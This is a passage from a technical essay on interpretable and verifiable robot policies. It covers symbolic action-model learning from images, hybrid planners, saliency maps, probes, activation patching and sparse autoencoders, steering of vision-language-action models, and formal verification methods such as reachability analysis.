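Suppose the first network gives "hand empty" a probability of 0.9, and the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to pick deleting this fact and 0 to pick adding it. The predicted value after pick is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the network then outputs 0.05 for the next picture, training adjusts all three components to reduce the difference.

The components can also agree with one another and all be wrong. For instance, picking a block up from the table looks much like taking it off another block. A wrong guess about which action occurred can distort the learned effects, which then reinforce the wrong guess. Xi and colleagues therefore run a constraint solver on three or four sequences at a time. It finds the logically consistent account closest to the networks' estimates, and the networks train on that account.

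ROSAME-2 recovered the correct action model in all six test settings, which included block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. This is a strong result for the part of the problem it addresses. But the pictures were grids of handwritten digits and letters or simple computer drawings, the sequences had only three to nine steps, and a human had supplied the words. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) relaxes another condition by allowing pictures that show only part of the state, but its learner again receives the actions and a symbolic description of the final state.

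*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026), by contrast, gives its system no vocabulary. The system learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a picture, the number of an action, and the picture that followed. A network first sorts the pictures into groups that are equivalent for planning. A constraint solver then constructs true-or-false facts for each group, along with preconditions and effects that explain the transitions. In a table-setting task with 3,000 real transitions, the network found 111 groups for 71 actual states, and the solver merged them into 71. The resulting plans reached the goal in every test, and the system did better than a version of LatPlan that also received the action numbers.

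It has two weaknesses for a reader of the model. First, if nobody recorded an action in a state, the solver treats that action as probably impossible there, though nobody may have tried it. Second, the 35 facts it invented for the table have no names, and the actions have no variables, so picking up the same cup from two places counts as two unrelated actions, and a new cup requires new data.

Bonet and Geffner mention LatPlan, ROSAME-2 and VISA (a 2026 system by Rakhman, Schulte and Geffner), and call learning from images challenging and the results mixed. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) also describes the accuracy of image-based methods as limited. This is hard to reconcile with ROSAME-2's error-free models, unless accuracy includes that of the networks that read the images. Stern (2026), in *Domain Model Learning in AI Planning*, calls learning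 a symbolic representation for planning "still ill-defined". Geffner wrote in 2021 that finding the right variables in raw data was a technical problem that researchers could solve, and by 2026 they had done so for small puzzles, mostly with help.

### A planner for the steps and a network for the movements

A hybrid system is only partly symbolic. A network extracts facts from camera images, a planner or a set of rules chooses the next step, and a learned skill carries it out. *Transferable Task Execution from Pixels through Deep Planning Domain Learning* describes an early example, Deep Planning Domain Learning. It learns a high-level model that predicts the values of many logical predicates, so that a robot can solve problems it didn't train on.

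Vision-language models have made the reading step easier. In *SYMBOLIZER*, a person supplies the predicates and a vision-language model decides from images which of them hold. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) learn a symbolic model from a handful of short demonstrations, given the robot's basic skills. The journal version (2026) reports success with new backgrounds, new types and numbers of objects, new goals and much longer tasks than in training.

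Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, present a hybrid called BISON that learns readable rules for the steps. It starts from demonstrations and works backwards from the goal. Suppose a robot moved to package a, picked it up, moved to the target and put it down:

1. Putting a down achieves the goal if the robot holds a and is at the target.
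2. Moving to the target makes that possible if the robot holds a and is somewhere else.
3. Picking a up makes that possible if the robot is at a with an empty hand.
4. Moving to a makes that possible if the robot is elsewhere with an empty hand.

BISON then replaces *a* and the cells with variables. This gives four rules that apply to any package and any target, and they are nearly the same as the rules Geffner wrote by hand for Delivery. The robot follows whichever applicable rule is closest to the goal, and a small network with fewer than 33,000 weights turns the chosen step into arm movements.

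Chen and colleagues trained BISON on 200 demonstrations with three objects in each of eight simulated environments and tested it with one to ten objects. It succeeded 79% of the time on average. Without the arm, the rules could handle problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million weights, completed almost none of the tasks, even after extra training on related ones.

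That comparison is weak evidence about robots with cameras, because SmolVLA worked from images and text, while BISON received the objects' positions as numbers, along with a ready-made function that turned them into symbolic facts. Chen and colleagues point out this difference themselves. A fairer comparison is with a network that received the same numbers and facts but no symbolic actions. That network often did worse than BISON when there were more than six objects, so the rules do seem to help with longer tasks.

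Bonet and Geffner's question about success rates also applies to BISON's 79%. Chen and colleagues could at least partly answer it by tracing many failures to the arm. In these cases the rules were right, but the arm drifted into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. An operator can also look up the rule behind each step and the facts that triggered it, which isn't possible when a network chooses the subtasks, as it can in π0.7.

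### Readable policies

A robot can also do without a model if its policy is readable. Geffner describes a method that learns rules like those for Delivery directly. A program generates a large pool of possible quantities from the predicates, such as the number of blocks above block x, and gives each a complexity score. A solver then finds rules that solve all the training problems using the quantities with the lowest total score. Two rules are enough to clear a block x. If the robot's hand is empty, it picks up a block from above x, and if it is holding a block, it puts that block aside.

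Others start from a trained network and look for something readable that behaves the same way. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network and concentrates on situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. That year, Verma and colleagues proposed programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which searches for a short program that acts like the network. One of their programs steered a simulated racing car.

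The inputs in these experiments were already meaningful. VIPER's tree for the video game Pong used the positions of the ball and paddle, and the racing program used readings such as speed. With a picture, each branch of an ordinary decision tree would compare one of 150,528 numbers with a threshold. A rule such as "If pixel 80,412 is brighter than 0.6, go left" is easy to read but doesn't explain the decision. The tree would also need separate branches for a package in each cell, and a slight movement of the camera could make all of them unreliable. The obvious remedy is to have a network find the objects first, but then only the steps after the network are readable.

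Bonet and Geffner describe a more recent attempt to extract a symbolic model from a network, in which Muñoz-Molina, Gómez and Geffner trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to judge whether a sequence of actions is possible. The sequences include test actions that are possible only if a certain fact holds. By checking which test actions the network accepts, a program can read off the state and reconstruct the actions' preconditions and effects. In a block-stacking domain, three designs scored above 0.99 on the training data, but on the test data one scored 0.998 and the others 0.24 and 0.36. A network's inductive biases evidently still matter a great deal, even when researchers know exactly what they want it to learn.

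### Does the symbol mean what its name suggests?

A readable model helps people only if they understand its words. In the model that Geffner's program learned for the Tower of Hanoi, a single predicate p has two meanings. When p is applied to two different objects, it means that one is on the other, and when it is applied to the same object twice, it means that nothing is on top of that object. SIFT found a relation that holds between two blocks when one is directly on the other, but the relation does not show which is on top. Both predicates are correct and useful for planning, but an engineer who labelled them "on" would misread some of the facts.

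Supporters can reply that a wrong name may mislead the reader but doesn't make the plan wrong. The meaning of p comes from the schemas, which show which actions require it and which change it, and anyone can test this on new problems. This is a good defence of the model's correctness but a weaker one of its readability, particularly when the model has 35 nameless facts.

The danger is greater when a predicate's name comes first. Suppose a vision-language model supplies the predicate "cup is clean", but the predicate actually detects whether the cup is on the drying rack. The plan would look sensible to everyone who read it. ROSAME-2 reduces this risk by tying its predicates to states that a person has described, but it needs those descriptions.

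### The network that reads the picture

In every system that starts from a camera, a neural network determines which facts count as true, and nobody can read that network. If it places package a in the wrong cell, the planner works correctly but plans from the wrong starting state.

Small error rates add up, too. In one of its block-stacking tests, ROSAME-2 got 97.8% of individual facts right. Each state has 36 facts, so if the errors were independent, the whole state would be right only 45% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but a planner generally needs all the relevant facts to be right together.

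When Ajith and Chamzas connected their system to a simulated arm, the network identified the arrangement of objects on the table with 100% accuracy, or 99.7% with added disturbances, as long as it was one of the 101 arrangements in the model. If the arm dropped something between two places, the network's output became unreliable and the system couldn't recover. The model had no fact for "the cup is lying halfway between its places", so the robot had no reliable description of the situation when a supervisor would most want one.

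The best reply is that a person can now check the output of the unreadable part. An engineer can show the network a thousand pictures and count how often it gets the fact at(a, 3, 1) right, and after a failed run can compare the recorded facts with the video. Nobody can do the same with the activations of a policy trained end to end. The engineer would still not know why the network misread a picture, but would know which fact to collect more pictures for.

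### What the symbols leave to the skills

A schema for folding a T-shirt can specify that the shirt must be flat beforehand and will be folded afterwards, but not how hard the robot should pull. Hybrids leave the movement to a learned skill, so the part of the behaviour that could tear the shirt or break a glass remains as opaque as before. Chen and colleagues say they have no guarantee of how well their low-level policy generalises.

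Dividing the work this way also requires that the arm can carry out any plan that is valid in the model, which planning researchers call the *downward refinement property*. The property fails, for example, when the model allows the robot to pick up one package while another blocks the gripper's path. An engineer can add a precondition for each obstacle, but that is the kind of hand-written knowledge that Sutton warned about. A program could learn the missing precondition from failed attempts, but only if its vocabulary includes a term for what went wrong.

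## The view that trained networks can be opened and explained

Interpretability researchers want to keep the capable network and work out what it computes after training. Unlike people who study human drivers, they can see every activation, and they can run the network again on the same picture, change one number and see whether the action changes. If this works, nobody has to give up a capable robot, such as one that folds laundry, to get a model they can understand.

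Analysing a trained network that was not built to be readable produces a *post-hoc explanation* of its decisions. Such an explanation can be plausible but wrong, so the better studies also alter the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

### Which parts of the picture mattered

Attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. The cheapest method uses gradients. For each pixel x, it calculates ∂f/∂x, which is how fast the score f of the chosen action would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. But Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that gradient maps are often hard to interpret, because a change that raises the score may not look like anything that could happen in a real picture. They blurred one small patch at a time instead:

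```
blurred picture  =  picture × (1 − M)  +  blurred copy × M
importance       =  ½ × ‖ scores(picture) − scores(blurred picture) ‖²
```

M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the blurred patch and fades to zero around it. Suppose blurring the package in the delivery robot's picture lowers the score for "pick" from 4 to 1, raises the score for "right" from 2 to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The importance of that patch is ½ × (3² + 1²) = 5. If blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.2, the corner's importance is 0.02. Repeating this across the picture gives a heat map called a saliency map.

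Greydanus and colleagues tried the method on policies for Atari video games. Their Pong policy beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that while the policy lined up this shot, its scores depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, so it might fail against another opponent. However, they blurred only the current frame, and the network had a memory, so it could have used the ball's position in earlier frames.

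They also trained some policies on pictures in which a few pixels at the top revealed an expert's move. These policies played as well as ordinary ones, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by their play, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels. When 31 students compared videos of a policy that used the hints and one that didn't, 15 thought the one using the hints was more robust and 11 chose the other. After seeing the maps, 8 chose the policy using the hints and 18 chose the other.

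In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that a weak policy was ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they discovered that it included no penalty for being caught.

Results from robot arms have been less clear. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, studied policies trained with the same method as the bottle-capping arm of Levine and colleagues. They weighted each motor by how far it moves the hand, and compared three attribution methods because no correct attribution map exists to check the results against. In a simulated door-opening task, image points unrelated to the door were rated more important than the others, yet the arm still opened the door. The policy may have used the background as a landmark, in which case it might fail in another room, or the map may have been misleading. An engineer could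 find out by changing the background.

### Why this action and not another

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026). Planning researchers answer such questions with *contrastive explanations*. The user names the action they expected, the program makes a plan that includes it, and the user can compare that plan with the original.

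Suppose the delivery robot is at (1, 1), package a is at (3, 1), package b is at (1, 2) and the target is at (5, 1). The robot sets off for b, and its owner asks why it did not fetch a first, since a is on the way to the target. The planner finds that fetching b first takes 14 actions in total, while fetching a first takes 18 because the robot then has to go back for b. This is a complete answer if the robot's aim was to use as few actions as possible.

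Marfil and colleagues place such questions on the top rung of Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which rises from seeing to doing to imagining what would have happened otherwise. Their example from planning is a system by Krarup and colleagues that extends the planning language PDDL2.1.

A policy learned from images has no planner to query. An engineer can instead force the action they expected in a simulator, let the policy continue and compare the outcomes. This may show that the policy's own choice was better, but not that the network chose it for that reason. Gjærum and colleagues, whom the review also lists, use decision trees with a simple formula at the end of each branch to produce counterfactual explanations of black-box models. These explanations are accurate only to the extent that the tree matches the network.

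### Reading and replacing activations

Even without labels, the delivery network's activations may contain the fact that the hand is empty. To find out, an engineer can run the network on thousands of pictures, note each time whether the hand is empty, and fit a simple formula to the activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

```
prediction  =  w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
```

This formula is called a *linear probe*. Fitting it doesn't change the policy. If the probe is correct on images that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains the fact in a form that later layers could easily use.

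Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted probes to four robot models. The probes had an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand and 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. They scored much lower for the movement the robot was about to make. Predicting the hand's position is not very impressive when the model receives the joint angles as an input. But one of the four, OpenVLA, received only a picture and an instruction, so the information about position must have come from the picture.

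A probe can't show whether a network uses the information the probe decodes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, for instance, probes could easily decode the instruction from a robot model's activations even when the instruction had little effect on what the robot did.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. The engineer records the activations in run A and copies them over those in run B:

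```
activations of layer ℓ in run B   ←   activations of layer ℓ in run A
```

If the robot in run B then behaves as in run A, the copied numbers contained whatever caused the difference in behavior. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports such a test with π0.5 on the simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks. The model succeeded 90% of the time with the right instruction and 6% with an empty one. When the researchers kept the instruction empty but copied in the backbone's activations from runs with the right instruction, success rose to 80%. The goal must therefore have been in those activations, although copying all the backbone's layers at once doesn't show which of them mattered. The same researchers also copied activations between different tasks to find out whether the policies had learned tasks or positions. In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applied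 attribution and patching to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that produce the actions, to find where they process language.

### Separating mixed activations

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand which fact to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the standard version, which researchers developed for language models:

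```
features        f  =  ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc )
reconstruction  x̂  =  W_dec f + b_dec
training minimises    ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ × (sum of f)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the last line rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes each active feature, so the network learns to describe every situation with few features.

This can undo superposition, the mixing of several quantities in each unit. Take again the two units that carry three quantities, with the first unit equal to a − b/2 − c/2 and the second to 0.87 × (b − c). A sparse autoencoder could learn these three features:

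```
f_a = ReLU( unit 1 )
f_b = ReLU( −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2 )
f_c = ReLU( −0.5 × unit 1 − 0.87 × unit 2 )
```

If only b is present, with a value of 1, the units are −0.5 and 0.87, and the features are correctly 0, 1 and 0. If a and b are both 1, the units are 0.5 and 0.87, and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right quantities but at half their strength. The method therefore works best when few quantities are present at once, an assumption that may be false for the network.

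A person still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the moments when it is active. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) speeds this up for robot models by measuring how many runs a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. People then label a sample of features by hand, and a classifier sorts the rest using these and a few other measures.

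An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features contain what the robot needs. For *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on robot models and found features for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. They also put the reconstructed activations back into the models to see how well the robots still performed. In π0.5, one version used activations averaged over the 50 steps of an action chunk. It reproduced over 95% of the variation in the activations, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it, which accounts for little of the variation but is essential to the task.

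### Planned moves inside a Sokoban network

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play it by reinforcement learning, without a planner or a model of the game. It played very well, and even better when given a few extra steps of computation before its first move. This looked like planning, but the network could also have been using a collection of good rules of thumb.

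Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this type. The network has three layers, runs through them three times per move, and stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each layer's memory. For every square, the researchers tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on future moves, so the researchers could label them only after the game was over.

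Each probe had only 160 weights and used only the network's 32 numbers for one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than control probes that received the board itself, so the network, not the probe, had worked out the future moves. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had extra time, and the network's ability to benefit from extra time emerged during training along with these predictions.

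The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. To the numbers g for a square they added the probe's weights w for the answer they wanted:

```
new g  =  g + w
```

The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

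| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same edit, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, so some meaningless edits also worked fairly often. The differences are still large, and the plans drawn from the edited networks changed along with the play.

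This network received a coded board rather than an image. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a colour image, though an unusually simple one with one pixel per square, and also tested harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and when they edited a box's planned direction, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all the other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Their probe for the agent's own path was also fairly accurate, but editing that path changed the agent's move in only 7% of cases. From probe accuracy alone, the researchers might have considered both probes equally good explanations.

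A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In one channel, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. They identified 59 channels that store parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

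They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. Small filters start short pieces of path beside the boxes and the targets.
2. Other filters extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

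The filters in the second step encode how each move changes a position. The network had therefore learned part of a model of the game without anyone programming it in, and people could find that part in the network.

Knowing the mechanism allowed the researchers to predict behaviour that they could not have predicted from the network's success rate. Although training penalised every step, the network prefers short routes because their two ends meet sooner, not because it compares lengths. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They also found that strengthening the extending filters by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

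Other researchers can reuse the probes of Bush and colleagues. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied them to two networks that played equally well, one with four layers and one with two. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. This may explain why the extra layers did not improve play.

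It is less clear how far the success extends to robots. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, and π0.7 has almost 4,000 times as many. The Sokoban network also has a fixed place for each square of the board, whereas a cup can appear anywhere in a camera image. The researchers knew the rules of the game and could guess what a plan would look like, which is harder to do for a task like folding a shirt.

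Even with these advantages, the work was slow. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and choose the best. The 2025 study found competing routes and something like a value for each. 21 channels remain unexplained.

### Steering robot arms

If a network represents "slow" somewhere, an engineer might be able to turn it up. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this with robot models whose backbones had first learned from text and images. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors w, each multiplied by an activation f that depends on the input:

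```
output   =  f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …
steering:   set f to a constant α for the chosen vectors
```

Each vector makes certain words more likely, so the researchers could look for vectors associated with words such as "fast" or "up". Many vectors had kept such meanings even though the models now produced only movements. In ten simulated tasks, the "fast" vectors produced hand movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones.

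For tests on a real UR5 arm, the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, without labelling which was which. The "low" and "slow" vectors worked, and had more effect than adding those words to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unsteered model's commands while the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show whether the arm could have finished the task at the slower speed.

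Steering with a constant can also be dangerous. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), constant steering raised a robot's hand so far that the hand hit the top of a microwave. A controller that adjusted the steering during the movement achieved task success rates of about 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues also adjust the steering as the robot moves. They use a probe to check whether a quantity is in the desired range and, if it is too low, make the smallest change that corrects the probe's prediction:

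```
add to x:   (minimum − prediction) × w / ‖w‖²
```

Suppose the probe's weights are 3 and 4, its prediction is 0.2 and the minimum allowed is 0.7. The method adds 0.06 to the first activation and 0.08 to the second, which raises the prediction by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The method adds nothing if the prediction is already in range.

This was tested with π0.5 on a real robot arm, in 50 runs per method and task. The table shows how often the robot behaved as intended.

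| Desired behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Constant steering (Häon and colleagues) | Steering with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are impressive results for a change that adds about 1% to the computing time. However, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The researchers fitted the probes to runs of the unsteered robot on the same tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform in other kitchens. They also checked only whether the robot handled the right object, not whether it finished the job. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety.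 The robot's behaviour may be out of range even when the formula keeps the probe's prediction in range.

Easier methods also exist for simple limits. In simulation, cutting off excessive commands worked well for keeping the hand above or below a certain height, and it requires no knowledge of the network. Steering is more useful for a rule like "no forks", which nobody can write as a limit on the hand's position.

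In a 2026 study, Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with features from sparse autoencoders, so they didn't have to choose the features in advance. Buurmeijer and colleagues report sorting the features by how general they were and testing them by adding and removing them. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the features could determine which object a real arm chose even when the instruction was empty.

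A method can steer a robot without explaining its behavior. Buurmeijer and colleagues can make the arm choose the handle more often than the rim, but their method doesn't explain why it previously chose the rim 86% of the time.

### What each kind of user could gain

Engineers have the most to gain. For the gripper that closes short of a bowl, a probe for the bowl's position could help them tell which of the two possible faults occurred. In the Ms. Pac-Man case, such a clue led to the actual fault, which was in the reward, not the network.

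Steering could give operators a way to set preferences that are hard to put into an instruction. It would be less useful to someone who lives with a care robot and wants to know what it would do if they fell, because a list of active features is not an answer to that question. They would learn more from a trial in a simulator.

Accident investigators could apply probes to a flight recorder's stored activations, and could train new probes after the accident if they still had the network. Safety certifiers would gain supporting evidence, for example that a policy's decisions depend on the person in the robot's path and not on the colour of the floor. This evidence would not be proof, because each test covers only the situations someone tried.

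Few results have been reported outside laboratories so far. Häon's and Buurmeijer's groups worked with simulators and research arms on short tasks, and neither describes a commercial robot that someone repaired or approved with these methods. Physical Intelligence routinely records more demonstrations after a failure, which doesn't require anyone to look inside the network. To improve on that routine, interpretability methods would have to reveal faults faster or reveal them before they cause a failure.

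## The view that behaviour should be proved safe or kept within proved limits

A robot can get a perfect score in 50 runs, as Buurmeijer and colleagues' did with the fork and the blender, and still fail occasionally. Researchers in formal verification want evidence that does not depend on the number of test runs. They write down what the robot must never do and describe mathematically how the robot and its surroundings change. Then they prove that the robot cannot break the rule in any run that fits this description.

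A person has to judge whether an explanation of a network is right, and people sometimes find wrong explanations convincing. A program can check a proof, so nobody has to understand what the network's activations mean. A safety certifier only needs to agree with the rule and the assumptions. However, the proof doesn't cover anything outside those assumptions. If a guarantee that the delivery robot stays on its grid assumes that its wheels never slip, the guarantee doesn't hold on a wet floor.

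### Stating a rule in temporal logic

A proof needs a rule with exactly one meaning. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a widely used language for such rules, linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". There are also operators for "at the next step" and "until". Take this sentence about the delivery robot: "The robot never drops a package outside the target cell, and package a eventually reaches the target." In temporal logic it becomes:

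```
□ ( dropping → robot_at_target )   ∧   ◇ a_at_target
```

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Each name stands for a fact that is either true or false at a given moment.

The robot can break the first half of the rule at a definite moment, but no finite run can break the second half, because the package might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes the second half possible to break. Signal temporal logic, an extension for continuous time and measured quantities, lets an engineer write ◇[0,60] for "within 60 seconds". It also gives the margin by which a run keeps or breaks a rule. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its closest approach was 0.7 metres, the margin is 0.2. If its closest approach was 0.4 metres, the margin is −0.1, which means the robot broke the rule.

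A precise rule can still fail to require the intended behaviour. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies the first half of the delivery rule. Manganaris and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot required only to keep returning to its charging station can comply by never leaving it.

They also point out that more expressive rules are harder to prove. Methods that handle nearly any temporal formula usually need a model with finitely many states, and the number of states can grow very quickly. Reachability analysis mostly handles rules of the form "reach this region and avoid that one". Barrier certificates can prove only that a system avoids unsafe states.

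The simplest checks cover a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of proving that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to go forward, as long as sensor noise stays within a stated limit. The survey calls this the most mature kind of verification for such policies. But it does not cover what happens after that decision, so a robot can still reach a dead end through a series of moves that each looked harmless.

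### Calculating everywhere the robot could go

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. It starts with a set of states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the robot is safe for the steps calculated.

Suppose a robot is x metres to the right of a line, and a very small network with one unit moves it back by u:

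```
x' = x + u        u = −0.5 × max(0, x)        0 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

Since x is never negative here, the robot always halves its distance, and x' lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to calculate such bounds, treats x and u as independent. It adds the range of u, −0.5 to 0, to the range of x, 0 to 1, which gives a range of −0.5 to 1 for x'. But x' could be −0.5 only if x were 0 in the first formula and 1 in the second. If there were a wall 0.25 metres to the left of the line, this calculation could not rule out a collision, even though the robot could never hit the wall.

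The error also grows with each step. After ten steps, interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 1, while the robot is within a millimetre of the line.

Better methods keep u as a formula in x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how a leading verification program does this in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. When x lies between 0 and 1, max(0, x) is x, so the program can compute x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which gives the exact range from 0 to 0.5.

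If x can be negative or positive, say between ℓ and h, no single straight line equals max(0, x). The program puts one line below it and one above:

```
a × x   ≤   max(0, x)   ≤   h × (x − ℓ) / (h − ℓ)        for any a from 0 to 1
```

For x between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, so x' is at least 0.75x − 0.25, which is never less than −1. With a = 0, the lower line gives x' ≤ x, so the upper bound on x' is 1, which is too cautious because the true maximum is 0.5. The program can look for a better slope, and a = 1 gives exactly 0.5. It can also split the range at zero and treat the halves separately, since the formula is exact on each.

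Splitting takes far more computation in a large network. Each unit whose input can be either negative or positive has two cases, so n such units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 29 such units, as many as ALVINN had in its hidden layer, there can be over 500 million. The calculation also needs a new copy of the network for every time step. Splitting the state instead also becomes impractical as variables are added, since ten pieces per variable make 100 regions for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names this "curse of dimensionality" as the weakness of reachability analysis.

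Verification programs avoid most of these cases in practice. Li and colleagues describe one that first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the rule with the simple bounds, and splits only the regions where the result is still unclear. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. If time runs out, the program returns "unknown", which doesn't mean the policy is unsafe.

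Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, applied this approach to the network and the moving system together. They tested their program, CLIPPER, on 12 standard tasks. The rule was true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those eight. On a task with a simple wheeled vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while one of the two most similar older programs took more than an hour and the other four and a half hours.

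The largest systems that CLIPPER proved safe had six state variables. It also calculated the reachable states of an aeroplane with 12 variables, but the rule was false in that task. CLIPPER and the five other programs all failed on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), which also had 12 variables. They also failed on a spacecraft docking task with only four variables, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty.

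### Grouping states in planning problems

Planning problems such as Delivery have discrete actions instead of continuous movement. Listing every state the policy can reach works for small problems, but larger ones soon have too many states. Predicate abstraction reduces the number by grouping all states for which a few yes-or-no questions have the same answers.

Suppose the delivery robot has enough charge for b more moves, and its charging station is d moves away. To be safe, b must never be less than d. On a five-by-five grid with the station in a corner and a battery that lasts 100 moves, there are 909 combinations of b and d. They fall into two groups, those where b is at least d and those where it is not.

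The robot starts in the safe group, and the proof has to show that it can't leave. A move towards the station lowers both b and d by one, so the robot remains safe. A move away lowers b and raises d by one, which takes the robot out of the safe group only if b equals d or d + 1. A solver therefore searches for a state in which b is one of these two values and the network gives its highest score to a move away. If there is no such state, the robot can't run out of charge on the way, however long it works.

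*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced this method for neural policies. Its advantage is that the solver deals with one decision at a time and needs only one copy of the network. Exact searches were still too slow to be practical, because the solver must consider separate cases for every unit in the network. The researchers therefore first let whole-number variables such as b take fractional values, so they could use a faster solver designed for neural networks. If this easier search finds nothing, the exact one is unnecessary.

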